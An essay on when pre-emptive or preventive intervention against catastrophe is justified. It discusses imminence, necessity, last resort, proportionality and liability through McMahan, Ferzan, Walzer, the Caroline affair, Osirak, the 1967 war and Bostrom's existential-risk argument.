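# When pre-emptive intervention against imminent catastrophe is justified

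## What counts as pre-emptive intervention

Pre-emptive intervention is the use of force or another drastic measure to stop a catastrophe before it happens. A state, a coalition or an international organisation may carry it out, and the act would ordinarily be wrong or unlawful, such as bombing another country's laboratory or confining people who have committed no crime. Most of the thinking about such acts comes from the ethics and law of war. Writers on existential risk have since considered their use against dangers that need not come from armies. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth, or permanently and drastically reduce what it could become. He proposed that states stay ready to act first against such dangers as a last resort.

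Most catastrophes are not both global and final. Bostrom sorts catastrophes by how many people they reach and whether those people can recover. A world war fought with conventional weapons reaches everyone, but humanity could eventually recover from it. A genocide can permanently destroy one people while the rest of humanity survives. The distinction matters because some arguments for acting first depend on the harm being both global and final, and they are much weaker when it is only one of the two.

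### Defence, pre-emption, prevention and precaution

Jeff McMahan's *Preventive War and the Killing of the Innocent* distinguishes three uses of force by how close the attack is. Defence repels an attack in progress, pre-emption stops one that is about to occur, and prevention stops one that the defender expects later. All three terms apply easily to other kinds of harm. Precaution, a term from health and environmental regulation, means taking measures against a possible serious harm before the evidence for it is conclusive, usually by regulating some activity.

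An invented case shows the differences. Norland has a hostile neighbour, Sudland, and the danger is an engineered virus that could kill much of the world's population.

- Precaution: nobody knows yet whether such a virus could spread between people, and Sudland has no plan to make one. Norland and other governments start to license laboratories that do this kind of work and restrict sales of the equipment.
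- Prevention: Norland's spies obtain a plan. Sudland is building a plant and means to release the virus in about three years. Norland bombs the half-built plant.
- Pre-emption: the virus exists, and aircraft carrying it stand fuelled on a runway, hours from take-off. Norland destroys them on the ground.
- Defence: the first aircraft is already spraying. Norland shoots it down.

With three years' warning, there is time for inspections, bribes, sanctions or a change of government in Sudland, but with a few hours' warning there is time for almost nothing. The evidence also usually improves as the harm gets closer, though the fuelled aircraft might still be part of a drill. McMahan points out that even an attacker in the middle of an attack may be incompetent, repent or collapse with a kidney stone, so a well-documented plan for next year can be more likely to cause harm than an attack in progress.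 He also observes that all defence is forward-looking in one sense, since nobody can defend against harm that has already happened. Shooting down the spraying aircraft, for example, would not remove the virus already in the air.

Governments often say "pre-emption" when they mean prevention. In its National Security Strategy of September 2002, the United States promised to act pre-emptively even when the time and place of an enemy's attack were uncertain. McMahan reads this as a claim to a right of prevention under a less contentious name. The name matters legally because, according to him, international lawyers disagree about whether a state may strike first even at an imminent attack, but agree that preventive war is illegal. Israeli officials likewise called their attack on Iran in June 2025 a pre-emptive strike, although its aim was to keep Iran from developing nuclear weapons.

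### Five conditions

Arguments about whether a particular intervention was right tend to turn on one of five conditions.

The imminence condition requires that the harm be about to happen. Some writers measure imminence by time and others by whether the last chance to stop the harm is passing, and the two measures can give different results. If Sudland were going to divide its virus among a hundred hidden stores tomorrow and release it next year, the harm would be a year away but the last chance to stop it would be today. A law article, *Self-Defense Without Imminence* (2019), argues for dropping the requirement because there is no reason to insist on it if force is already the only way to stop the attack.

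Necessity requires the defender to choose the least harmful available means of averting the threat. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021), harm to a culpable attacker counts for less than harm to his victim or a bystander, and the chance of success also matters. If killing an attacker gives the victim a 0.9 chance of survival and breaking the attacker's arm gives a 0.1 chance, killing still seems necessary. If breaking his arm gave a 0.7 chance, killing would perhaps not be necessary.

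Last resort is the condition that no less harmful option has a reasonable prospect of averting the threat. *Proportionality and Necessity* (2014) treats it as the version of necessity that applies to the decision to go to war. Definitions differ, and the choice of definition can change whether an intervention meets the condition. In *The Last of Last Resort*, Aloyo (2014) says the most plausible version requires a state to first exhaust every peaceful option with a reasonable chance of success. *Last Resort and Proportionality* instead defines last resort as the least evil means of resistance. A trade embargo that starves a population is peaceful, so Aloyo's wording would require trying it before a raid on one building, even though the embargo could easily be the greater evil.

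Proportionality requires that the harm done by acting not be excessive in relation to the harm averted. An act can be necessary and still fail this test: you may not kill someone even if that is the only way to stop her from slapping you. The chance of success also matters, because a war that is unlikely to reach its goal does great damage for little expected benefit. *Proportionality and Necessity* also gives more weight to the harms an act directly causes than to the benefits it produces. On that view, a government cannot justify a strike merely by showing that it would save slightly more lives than it took.

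A person is liable to defensive harm if they have done something that makes them a legitimate target of it. Someone who is trying to commit murder, for example, is not wronged if his victim hits back, provided the blow is necessary and proportionate. A person who is not liable keeps the right not to be harmed, and anyone who overrides that right needs what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a lesser-evil justification. This is harder to establish because the good achieved must far exceed the harm. The injured person also has a claim to compensation afterwards.

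### Interventions other than war

Most of this vocabulary comes from the ethics of war, and some of it fits other interventions badly, with asteroids as the extreme case. Bostrom estimates that an asteroid would need to be more than a kilometre across, and probably three to ten, to cause human extinction. He writes that if astronomers detected one in time, there would be a good chance of diverting it with a rocket carrying a nuclear bomb. This would be drastic action taken before the harm, but the question of liability would not arise, because an asteroid has no rights to override and cannot change its mind. It would also be better to act early, since a small push years ahead has the same effect as an enormous one in the final weeks. A rule that required imminence, in the sense of closeness in time, would therefore forbid the best option. This suggests that the rule is appealing largely because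 the threats in war come from people, whose plans are hard to read and may change.

Compulsory quarantine is a pre-emptive intervention against people. Health officials confine travellers who may have caught a deadly disease, before anyone knows whether they did. The travellers have done nothing to make themselves liable. McMahan uses quarantine as his model for coercion justified by the need to protect others, as opposed to punishment, which requires an offence. He applies it to an imaginary child whose genes make him almost certain to become a killer. He concludes that confining the child might be permissible but would still wrong him, and that society would owe him as normal and happy a life as it could arrange. A fortnight in a hotel is a much smaller wrong, but the justification has the same structure. Quarantine averts a large harm by imposing a smaller one on someone who did not deserve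 it, and society owes that person something afterwards. Quarantine is also an everyday example of readiness, meaning a capability, a plan and public acceptance that exist before any particular threat appears. Bostrom lists rehearsing emergency quarantine procedures among the cheaper protections against pandemics.

Sabotage of a dangerous project falls between quarantine and war. Norland's agents might corrupt the software that runs Sudland's fermenters, so that the plant fails and perhaps nobody dies. An air raid on a single facility is cruder but has a similar purpose. In 1981 Israel bombed Osirak, a nuclear reactor that French engineers were building in Iraq, and chose a Sunday, when the engineers would be away. McMahan classes the raid as prevention and thinks there is a very strong case that it was legitimate, partly because the target was a building. He adds that bombing the reactor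 once it was running would have released radioactive material on a catastrophic scale, so Israel could reasonably believe that its last realistic chance was about to pass. The raid therefore comes close to pre-emption by the second measure of imminence, even though any Iraqi bomb was still some way off.

The boundary between precaution and prevention can also blur. Licensing laboratories is precaution, but if a country refuses to join the licensing scheme and the others threaten to destroy its laboratories, they have moved to prevention, even though they are enforcing the same rule. Retaliation for its own sake is clearly outside the subject, because it responds to a harm already done.

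### Two ways of being wrong

A government that must decide before the harm occurs can err by acting when no catastrophe is coming or by waiting when one is.

If one takes their stated reason at face value, the United States and its allies made the first kind of mistake in 2003, when they invaded Iraq to remove weapons of mass destruction that it did not have. Unwarranted intervention is a slightly wider category, which also includes acting on a real threat that was too weak to justify the harm done and acting when milder means would have been enough. Norland's bombing was unwarranted if Sudland's plant was making cattle vaccine, or if it was making the virus but Sudland would have closed it in return for a trade agreement.

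Someone can act wrongly in this sense without acting unreasonably. Before the first atomic test, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have, but Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk at the time, because people can only decide on the probabilities available to them. Someone who had sabotaged the test for that reason would have prevented no catastrophe, but might still have had a respectable argument. How probable must the harm be, and on what evidence, before someone may act to prevent it? Alexander (2011) remarks in *Self-Defense* that all self-defence comes before the act it is meant to prevent, and that almost none of the very large literature on self-defence addresses this question.

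Writers on existential risk worry most that the second mistake, waiting too long, could be impossible to correct. Societies learned to manage fires, epidemics and car accidents by trial and error, studying what went wrong and changing the rules. Bostrom argues that this method cannot work for existential risks, because there is no opportunity to learn from the error. A policy of waiting for clear proof could look sensible every year until it failed, and by then it would be too late to revise it. He adds that democracies find it hard to act before they have seen a danger demonstrated, and with existential risks the first demonstration might be the catastrophe itself.

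This is a good argument about extinction, but it is weaker for lesser catastrophes, since survivors of a terrible pandemic can prepare for the next one. It also makes an unwarranted strike look easier to correct than it is. A government can change its policy afterwards but can't undo the deaths, and to correct even the policy it must first find out that the strike was unwarranted. If Norland bombs the plant and no plague follows, that is equally consistent with the strike having prevented a plague and with there having been no threat. The Iraq error came to light because the invaders occupied the country and could search it, which will often not be possible. A first strike can also cause the kind of disaster it was meant to stop. Bostrom describes how two roughly balanced rivals, each with a strong incentive to strike first in a crisis, could cause global destruction.

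### Four positions

People disagree about which of these two mistakes to guard against and who should do it. Their views fall into roughly four positions, some of which are compatible.

1. Only an imminent attack justifies striking first.
2. When the harm would be catastrophic and irreversible, a state or coalition may act earlier than that as a last resort, and should keep itself ready to do so.
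3. Only an institution that answers to others, such as the United Nations Security Council, may authorise a first strike, however strong the case for it looks to the state that feels threatened.
4. States should not keep such a readiness or accept such a permission at all, because it will spread to unwarranted cases: the political theorist Michael Walzer, whose argument McMahan takes up, expects it to encourage wars that governments wrongly believe, or merely claim, to be necessary for their defence.

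## The view that only an imminent attack justifies striking first

Lawyers usually trace the imminence rule to a British raid on an American steamboat, the *Caroline*. In December 1837, rebels against British rule in Canada held Navy Island, a Canadian island in the Niagara River, and were firing on the British shore. The *Caroline* brought them supplies. On the night of 29 December, a British force crossed to the American side, attacked the ship at its dock, killed an American named Amos Durfee, set the ship on fire and sent it over Niagara Falls. Forcese's *Impasse* describes an affidavit in which an American captured by the raiders said he had heard the watch tell the crew to sleep well, because they would be ferrying more men to the island the next day.

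Sir Francis Bond Head, the lieutenant-governor of Upper Canada, called the raid a necessary measure of self-defence. According to Naval Marine Archive's *The case of Alexander McLeod*, the American Secretary of State, John Forsyth, replied that the facts available to him ruled this out. In April 1841 his successor, Daniel Webster, wrote that Britain had to show a necessity of self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation", a phrase lawyers still quote. He added that even such a necessity would not justify unreasonable or excessive acts.

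Taken literally, Webster's test would rule out almost any military operation, since a government that has had time to plan a raid has had a moment for deliberation. In *The Merits of the Case*, Forcese quotes a historian who thought that the *Caroline* raid itself hardly met the test. The raid was also an odd basis for a rule about striking first, because the rebels were already shooting. Lawyers who rely on Webster today generally take him to mean that the attack must be about to happen and that force must be the only way to stop it.

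### The two readings of the Charter

The United Nations Charter of 1945 put even this limited permission in doubt. Article 2(4) forbids states to threaten or use force against one another. Article 51 makes an exception for the "inherent right" of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", until the Security Council has taken the measures needed to keep the peace. In *Defending Imminence* (2004), the legal theorist Kimberly Kessler Ferzan describes two readings of this exception. Restrictionists read "if an armed attack occurs" as a condition, so a state must wait until the attack has happened. Anti-restrictionists emphasise the word "inherent" and read the Charter as preserving a right that states already had, including the right to meet an imminent attack within Webster's limits.

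The drafting history favours the restrictionists. The United States proposed the words "armed attack", and Harold Stassen, one of the leaders of its delegation, said that the right of self-defence was meant to begin only after an attack. The great powers expected to deal with threats before that point together, through the Security Council.

Anti-restrictionists point to what states have said since, and their best evidence may be the reaction to Israel's raid on the Osirak reactor in 1981. Israel openly claimed a right of anticipatory self-defence, and the Security Council unanimously condemned the raid. Ferzan reports that some governments said only an actual attack could justify force, but many others seemed to accept the principle and objected that an Iraqi attack had not been imminent. Britain applied Webster's test. A government that condemns a strike for failing a test seems to accept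 that another strike could pass it, although diplomats sometimes make arguments they do not believe.

The imminence rule is therefore the more permissive of the two readings, although it sounds strict. Neither reading allows a state to go to war over an attack it expects in a few years.

### The case for a strict rule

In *Preventive Intervention After 9/11*, the philosopher Steven Lee gives several reasons against striking before an attack is imminent. If the expected attack is at some indefinite point in the future, there is always something else to try first, such as negotiation, alliances or stronger deterrence, so a preventive war can hardly be a last resort. It is also likely to be disproportionate. The danger comes from the intentions of the other side's rulers, so ending it usually means removing them from power, and a war for unconditional surrender causes enormous suffering.

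The second of these reasons applies better to invasions than to raids. In 1981, for example, Israel bombed a building in Iraq without trying to overthrow the government. The argument about last resort is stronger, but it depends on the alternatives staying open until the attack is close. They would not if Sudland were about to divide its virus among a hundred hidden stores.

Lee's other main argument is that rules about force succeed when they draw a bright line, and that a rule permitting some preventive wars could not draw one, because governments would have to make controversial judgments in which they have a stake. Norland's generals would be assessing a threat to Norland, and their budget and perhaps their careers would depend on the answer. This seems right, but Lee's example of a bright line is a rule against ever using force first, which would also forbid Norland to destroy the fuelled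 aircraft on the runway. An imminence rule is blurrier, and Lee himself asks how soon "very soon" is and why a difference in time should make a moral difference.

He prefers the criterion of the international lawyer Yoram Dinstein, who would let a state strike once its opponent has begun an "incipient armed attack", meaning that the opponent has committed itself, apparently irreversibly, to attacking. The first strike then intercepts an attack that has started, even though no bomb has landed. This criterion also fits the wording of Article 51 better. It can be stricter than a time limit, however. An hour before take-off, Sudland's attack is plainly about to happen, but Sudland could still order its aircraft to stand down, so it is arguable whether the attack has become irreversible.

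### Walzer's conditions and the war of 1967

Michael Walzer, in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), draws the line elsewhere. He rejects the old doctrine that a state may go to war because a neighbour is growing strong enough to upset the balance of power. But he also thinks Webster's test too narrow, and says that a state may strike first at the point of "sufficient threat" rather than imminent attack. He means three things by this:

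- the enemy has a manifest intent to injure;
- it is preparing actively enough to make that intent a real danger;
- the situation is one in which waiting greatly magnifies the risk.

The third condition considers how much waiting would increase the danger, rather than how soon the attack would come. Suppose that Sudland's half-built plant will produce nothing for three years, and that Norland could bomb it next year just as easily as today. Norland would lose little by waiting, so Walzer's test forbids the raid for now. In the case of the hidden stores, Norland would lose nearly everything by waiting, so the test could permit a strike that Webster's would forbid. Norland would still have to satisfy the other two conditions, and a plan that only its own spies have seen is barely "manifest".

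Walzer's example of a legitimate first strike is Israel's attack on Egypt on 5 June 1967, according to SuperSummary's study guide to *Just and Unjust Wars*. In the preceding weeks, Egypt had closed the Straits of Tiran, an international waterway, to Israeli ships and massed troops on the border. President Nasser had threatened Israel and gained command of the armies of Jordan and Iraq. The attack is also defensible without Walzer's wider test. In FindLaw's *How Would the Bush Administration's Claims of Self-Defense* (2002), the law professor George Fletcher counts Egypt's behaviour as an imminent attack and the Osirak reactor as only a potential threat.

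The Six Day War is of limited use as a legal precedent for striking first. Most states declined to condemn Israel. The legal scholar Thomas Franck, whom Ferzan quotes, inferred that they thought an Egyptian attack imminent and Israel's decision reasonable, though he added that this was not an open-ended endorsement of anticipatory self-defence. But Israel had not asked them to endorse anticipatory self-defence. *Does the Six Day War Support "Elongated" Imminence?* (Opinio Juris, 2013) points out that Foreign Minister Abba Eban called the blockade an act of war, so that it no longer mattered who had fired first. States may have accepted that claim about blockades, so their failure to condemn Israel is weak evidence that they thought a state may strike before any attack has begun.

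### Imminence as evidence

The most obvious moral reason to require that an attack be close is that closeness is evidence that harm will follow. An enemy who is already attacking will very probably do harm if nobody stops him, and one who is about to attack will probably do harm too. Predictions about more distant attacks are less reliable. Since a defender has to discount the harm by its probability, war soon looks disproportionate as the threat becomes more distant.

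McMahan takes this answer seriously but shows that it cannot support a sharp line. He begins with three conditions under which many people feel that a preventive war would be justified. There must be compelling evidence that a state or organisation will attack unjustly. It must be possible to remove the threat now, whereas defence later would be impossible or less effective, or would bring much greater losses. Peaceful means must have failed or be likely to fail. None of these conditions requires the attack to be imminent.

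His Paralysis Case meets all three conditions. You have an illness that will leave you completely but temporarily paralysed in about a week. An old enemy learns of this and tells you that he will kill you while you cannot move. You overhear him explaining the plan to an accomplice, and in his house you find a diary that sets it out in detail and says the likelihood of being caught will not deter him. You go to the police without the diary, but your enemy, a former psychiatrist, persuades them that you are delusional. You cannot hide, because only one hospital has the life support you need, and McMahan stipulates that you cannot hire a bodyguard.

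He thinks you would be justified in killing your enemy now, and it is hard to disagree if one accepts everything he stipulates. The attack is a week or more away, but it could still be more likely to kill you than an imminent one. To use invented numbers, a drunk lunging at you with a knife might have a one-in-five chance of killing you, and the man with the diary nine in ten. If imminence matters only as evidence that harm is likely, other evidence of likely harm should be able to take its place.

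McMahan's example also shows why ordinary criminal law can reasonably be stricter than morality. The law usually denies people a right of preventive self-defence because they are supposed to go to the police. It lets them defend themselves when an attack is seconds away because there is no time to get help. In the Paralysis Case there was plenty of time, but the police were no help.

An attack by a government is harder to predict than an attack by a man whose character you know and whose diary you have read. A state's decision to attack depends on ministers, generals and factions who want different things and respond to different pressures. McMahan suggests looking through last month's newspapers and counting how many predictions about the behaviour of states were correct. Lee cites the political scientist Richard Betts, who thinks that a state can almost never be sure enough that war is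 inevitable to justify starting one. So imminence may be an excellent rule of thumb for states, and one could even treat it as a fixed rule, because governments tend to overrate their own intelligence reports. But it would be a rule for coping with bad evidence, and it would not explain why a state with unusually good evidence was wrong to act early.

### Imminence as aggression

Ferzan thinks the evidential account misses the purpose of the imminence requirement. She starts with two seemingly very different challenges to the rule, the American invasion of Iraq and the cases of women who kill violent husbands in their sleep. Judy Norman, for example, shot her husband while he slept, after enduring about twenty years of beatings, forced prostitution and death threats. She had tried to leave several times, and each time he found her and beat her. The Supreme Court of North Carolina held in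 1989 that the jury did not have to consider self-defence, because no attack had been imminent.

Many criminal lawyers concluded from such cases that the law should drop the imminence requirement and require only that force be necessary. In their best-known example, from Paul Robinson, a kidnapper tells his captive that he will kill him in a week, and brings him food every morning until then. The captive could escape by killing the kidnapper on any of those mornings. Robinson thinks it absurd to make the captive wait until the kidnapper is standing over him with a knife.

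Ferzan agrees about the captive but rejects the general principle, and she has a good counterexample. A and B are friends who both carry guns. A is the quicker shot and has a violent temper. B is having an affair with A's wife and reasonably believes that she will eventually confess, that A will then try to kill him, and that B will be unable to defend himself. If the right of self-defence begins as soon as the defender needs to act, B may shoot A today, even though A has done nothing and does not intend to do anything.

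Killing A might save B's life, but Ferzan would call it self-preference, her term for saving oneself by harming people who have not attacked. She compares it to the English case of Dudley and Stephens, in which shipwrecked sailors killed and ate the cabin boy. They may have needed to do it to survive, but the boy was no threat to them. Self-defence, by contrast, is a response to another person's aggression. Ferzan describes imminence as the "actus reus" of aggression, using the criminal law term for the act that a crime requires in addition to a guilty mind.

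Under her argument, if a potential threat were enough to justify an attack, two hostile countries that were both arming could each claim a right to attack the other, and nobody could say which was defending itself. Ferzan quotes the philosopher David Luban, who worries that preventive war would turn routine decisions about weapons, alliances and the stationing of troops into grounds for attack. Like McMahan, she thinks that the American strategy of 2002 simply abandoned the imminence requirement.

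Ferzan replies to Robinson's example of the captive that kidnapping is itself an attack, which the victim may end by force whether or not the kidnapper also plans to kill him. She thinks the same holds for a woman who truly cannot leave. McMahan offers a variant that is harder for this reply to handle. A violent, jealous husband is holding his wife captive, but in two days the army will send him overseas for a year. Two days' captivity alone is not bad enough to justify killing him, but she also reasonably fears that he will kill her before he goes, though no attack is imminent. McMahan believes that the captivity and the threat together could justify killing him in his sleep. If so, a threat that is not imminent can help to justify lethal force. Ferzan could answer that the captivity is still the attack that permits the wife to use force, and that the threat affects only how much force is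 proportionate, but this would bring her view quite close to McMahan's.

Ferzan makes a larger concession over an example from Robert Schopp. Two hikers are crossing a desert, almost out of water, and one has repeatedly tried to kill the other. The attacker now overtakes his victim, holding a box of rat poison, and vows to poison the next water hole once he has filled his own canteen. The victim has a sprained ankle and cannot catch up, so he must act now or not at all. Ferzan says the victim may kill the attacker, and admits that the imminence requirement is sometimes too restrictive. In her view, the earlier attempts, the stated intention and the present ability to carry it out already amount to aggression.

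After that concession, her article seems to defend a requirement that the other side has done something hostile, more than it defends imminence. The closeness of an attack is one sign of hostile action. Walzer's requirement of active preparation is much the same. On this account, Sudland would probably count as an aggressor while it was hiding a finished weapon that it meant to use, even if the attack were a year away, but a careless laboratory that might release a virus by accident probably would not. Bombing the laboratory might still be the lesser evil, but Norland could not call the raid self-defence and might owe compensation.

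### Imminence and liability

Aggression matters partly because aggressors can lose their own claim not to be harmed. In the traditional theory of just war, soldiers lose their immunity by actively posing a threat. When a state attacks before there is any threat, its victims still have their immunity. McMahan quotes Walzer's objection that such a war is waged against soldiers "engaged in entirely legitimate (non-threatening) activities". Like the child with a killer's genes, these soldiers have not done anything yet.

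McMahan accepts that liability is essential but thinks it can begin much earlier than the traditional theory allows. In his view, moral responsibility for an unjust threat makes someone liable, and he describes three ways to acquire that responsibility before an attack is under way.

The least controversial way to become liable to defensive force is to commit an offence that helps to create the later danger. The husband who holds his wife captive does this, whereas cheating on his taxes would not make him liable, however violent he was. McMahan applies the idea to Egypt's closure of the Straits of Tiran in 1967, which arguably violated Israel's rights, though not gravely enough to justify a war. But the closure was connected with the threat of an Egyptian attack and was evidence for it, and war may have been a proportionate response to the closure and the threat together. He argues similarly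 about a hypothetical Iraq that had possessed banned weapons in 2003. Keeping them would have breached the 1991 ceasefire and made a later attack possible.

A person can also become liable by taking the first steps of a plan. Conspiracy law punishes people before they carry out a crime, but only because they have already done something towards it. The enemy with the diary has begun a series of acts meant to end in murder. McMahan thinks Osirak comes close to this case. Iraq had so much oil that it hardly needed a reactor for electricity, and an official newspaper in Baghdad had written that the reactor was for use against "the Zionist enemy". The comparison is rather loose, since the diary contained a detailed plan for one killing, whereas McMahan grants that Israel had no particular attack at a particular time to fear.

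McMahan's third way of becoming liable is merely to form the intention to kill. In a variant of the Paralysis Case, your enemy has decided to kill you but has planned nothing, and he tells you of his decision because he wants you to know that you are beaten. McMahan thinks the decision alone makes the enemy liable, because it greatly raises the risk that you will die and the enemy is responsible for that. Ferzan disagrees, arguing that a new intention is hard to tell from a passing wish and that people may still drop an intention they have formed. Their views differ little in practice. McMahan jokes that an infallible "intentionometer" would transform the ethics of prevention, but says that without one the evidence will almost never be good enough to act on.

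Finally, McMahan argues that even a preventive war against an enemy with very wicked plans may not be perfectly just, because it would mostly kill soldiers who may not be liable for those plans. The people liable are those who made the plans, usually politicians and senior officers, and they are seldom feasible targets. While the attack is still being planned, the soldiers may have done nothing to bring it about and may not know that the plan exists. Some will have left the army before the date of the attack.

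McMahan considers two arguments that these soldiers are liable anyway. The first is that they are disposed to obey if ordered to fight an unjust war. But that is true of nearly all soldiers, and Stanley Milgram's experiments in the 1960s showed that most people will inflict unjust harm when an apparent authority tells them to, so this argument would make almost everybody a legitimate target. The second is that volunteers, by enlisting, committed themselves in advance to whatever their government decided. McMahan finds this quite plausible, but it applies much more weakly to conscripts, who bear very little responsibility for a plan they have never heard of, and not at all to people who will be civilians again by the time their government would attack. He concludes that a preventive war always involves deliberate attacks on some people who are barely liable and others who are not liable at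 all.

This is probably the best reason to treat a distant attack differently from an imminent one, though it does not separate the two cleanly. A conscript in a tank on the border the night before an invasion may have no more choice than he had in barracks a year earlier, but he is now taking part in the attack, and stopping him helps to stop it.

McMahan thinks a state may override the constraint against attacking innocent people only if not going to war would be disastrous, judged impartially by counting the other side's people as well as its own. He thinks governments will rarely be able to show this about an ordinary war, partly because preventive wars themselves tend to have bad consequences. It would be easier to show about a virus that could kill much of the world's population, if the evidence for the virus were good.

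## The view that catastrophe justifies a last-resort readiness to strike first

Bostrom thinks a danger to all humanity can justify striking long before any attack is imminent. He makes the argument in one short section of his 2002 paper and builds it around an imagined invention.

### The nanotechnology case

A leading laboratory has just built an assembler, a machine that can make a large range of objects, atom by atom, from a design, some chemicals and a supply of energy. It could make replicators, robots the size of bacteria that feed on dirt or other organic matter and copy themselves. If someone released them, they could eat the biosphere. Bostrom adds three details that make the situation worse:

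- Replicators are much easier to build than a reliable defence against them, which would have to work like an immune system for the whole planet.
- Designs for dangerous replicators may already be on the internet.
- Other laboratories will soon have assemblers too, because scientists have published nearly all the research except the last few stages.

He predicts that the technology would soon reach hostile governments and hate groups, and eventually lone psychopaths, and that sooner or later one of them would release a replicator. He concludes that the only option is to stop assemblers from spreading until a defence is in place.

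Bostrom calls this pre-emption, but by the usual definitions it is prevention, because the release could be years away and nobody knows who will do it. The last chance to stop it could still come early, since a technology is extremely hard to take back once many people have it.

Bostrom would prefer to regulate assemblers by international agreement. The regulation he has in mind would limit their uses for a time and include thorough monitoring, but would not ban them. He hopes that most countries would sign up willingly. But safety from extinction is a global public good, so countries enjoy it whether or not they helped to pay for it. Some might refuse to join, and with this technology a single breach could be fatal. Paying them to join might not work either, even if everyone would be better off with a treaty. Bostrom attributes this to strategic bargaining without elaborating. For example,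 if 190 countries have signed and the treaty is useless without the last three, each of the three can demand an enormous payment and so has a reason to sign last.

The coalition would therefore begin with pressure. If every effort at persuasion failed, it would use or threaten force to make the remaining countries join. Bostrom describes this as a responsibility, not merely a permission. In his view, the need to prevent the destruction of humankind overrides the usual rule against violating another country's sovereignty.

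Besides this lesser-evil justification, he argues that a country which goes ahead without sufficient regulation commits an act of aggression, even if it has not started any violence. He says it puts the rest of the world at greater risk than if it had fired several nuclear missiles in random directions. Ferzan would probably disagree that this is aggression, since on her account an aggressor must have done something hostile. The missile comparison has some force, because someone who fires at random has no particular victim in mind either, and few people would object to stopping him. But a missile does its damage directly, whereas most of the danger from an assembler comes from what thieves and psychopaths might do with it later. The laboratory that built the first assembler also created this danger, and it may well be in a country that belongs to the coalition. If the coalition decides what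 regulation is "sufficient", it both defines the offence and punishes it.

Bostrom also holds that the coalition's intervention should be decisive enough to reduce the threat to an acceptable level, and no greater than that requires. He suggests it may be appropriate to compensate the people of the offending country, many of whom bear little or no responsibility for what their leaders did. This suggestion fits poorly with the charge of aggression and makes the intervention look more like quarantine than self-defence, because he concedes that much of the harm would fall on people who are not liable to be harmed.

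In the last step of his argument, he calls for readiness and not just permission because he expects democracies to hesitate until they have seen a danger demonstrated. He therefore wants many people to recognise the moral case before a danger arises. He says nothing in this section about weapons, budgets or chains of command, so the readiness he describes is mainly a matter of public opinion.

### What the argument takes for granted

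The argument applies only if the danger is existential, persuasion has failed, and the coalition uses no more force than it needs. It also depends on three other assumptions, which Bostrom builds into the case.

He assumes that catastrophe is highly probable if nobody acts. One could read this as another condition, but he doesn't say how high the probability must be or how a government would establish it, which would be the main dispute in a real case. His own paper shows how hard such forecasts are. He listed the ways humanity might suddenly go extinct, roughly in order of probability, and put the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first. More than twenty years later, nobody has built an assembler of the kind he described. That does not prove him wrong about the long run, but a government that had treated the danger as urgent in 2002 would have acted much too early.

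Bostrom also assumes that the coalition knows whom to act against. A country that openly refuses to sign is easy to identify, but it is much harder to detect a country that signs and cheats, or a laboratory that hides its work from its own government. He points out that nanotechnology, unlike nuclear weapons, would not need rare isotopes or large, easily identified factories.

Finally, he assumes that the intervention works. If a single release is enough to destroy the biosphere, destroying most of the assemblers achieves little. An air raid on a laboratory in Sudland would leave the designs on the internet and give the surviving scientists a grievance. The coalition would need inspectors in every country for years, until somebody had built the defence. That would be closer to a permanent world police than to the bombing of Osirak. In 2019, Bostrom considered surveillance on roughly that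 scale.

These assumptions are in tension, because the easier a technology is to copy and hide, the more dangerous it is and the less a strike can do about it. A strike works best against something large, expensive and slow to replace, such as a nuclear reactor.

Later in the same paper, Bostrom proposes a rule he calls maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an okay outcome, meaning any outcome that avoids existential disaster. He does not apply the rule to strikes, but it can count against a strike that might fail or cause another disaster. Suppose that without a strike there is a 30% chance that replicators destroy the biosphere, which leaves a 70% chance of an okay outcome. A strike would halve the danger to 15%, but would also carry a separate 20% chance of starting a nuclear war from which humanity never recovered. The chance of escaping both would be 0.85 × 0.8, or 68%, so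 under maxipok, the coalition should not strike.

But maxipok takes no account of harm short of existential disaster. It would favour a strike that killed ten million people if the strike raised the chance of an okay outcome from 70% to 70.001%. Bostrom says that maxipok is only a rule of thumb and that there are other moral aims. In a later paper, *Existential Risk*, he describes it as a "strongly action-guiding principle for utilitarian concerns", which sounds firmer but applies only to people who share those concerns.

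### The American strategy of 2002

In September 2002, a few months after Bostrom's paper appeared, the Bush administration made a similar-sounding argument in the fifth chapter of its National Security Strategy, *Prevent Our Enemies from Threatening Us, Our Allies, and Our Friends*. The chapter begins by describing the Soviet Union, at least after the Cuban missile crisis, as a cautious enemy that the threat of retaliation could deter. Rogue states and terrorists, the administration argued, were more willing to gamble and saw weapons of mass destruction as "weapons of choice", which they could hide and use without warning. Lawyers had usually treated the visible mobilisation of armies, navies and air forces as the sign of an imminent threat, but a hidden weapon gives no such sign. The administration therefore wanted to "adapt the concept of imminent threat" to the new enemies.

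The central claim of the 2002 US National Security Strategy was that "the greater the threat, the greater is the risk of inaction", and so the more compelling the case for early action. President Bush's introduction, quoted by NORTHCOM, the American military command for North America, promised action against emerging threats "before they are fully formed". Brookings' *The New National Security Strategy and Preemption* and McMahan both describe the strategy as extending to preventive war. According to Brookings' *Preventive Force in US National Security Strategy*, the United States had used preventive force before, but a formal doctrine was new.

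The central claim is partly reasonable, because a larger harm is worth guarding against at a lower probability. This is why people insure their houses against fire but don't insure their umbrellas against loss. However, the claim covers only the risk of inaction, and it sets no minimum probability. The size of the threat also can't have been the main reason for the change of policy, because according to the same chapter, none of the new threats rivalled the destructive power of the Soviet arsenal. If size had been enough, the United States would have had a much better case for attacking the Soviet Union. The argument depends on the claim that deterrence would fail against the new enemies, which was a judgement about how a few foreign leaders would behave and was hard to check.

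The White House said that the United States would not use force against every emerging threat and that countries should not use pre-emption "as a pretext for aggression". It promised to improve intelligence, assess the most dangerous threats jointly with allies, and use measured force aimed at a specific threat. It also listed milder measures, such as diplomacy, arms control and export controls, but did not say that these had to fail before it used force.

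That is one difference from Bostrom, who requires persuasion to have failed. The harm also differs in scale. The administration feared attacks far worse than those of 11 September 2001, but the United States would have survived them, so Bostrom's argument about having no second chance does not apply. He also stipulates that catastrophe is highly probable, whereas the administration argued for acting despite uncertainty.

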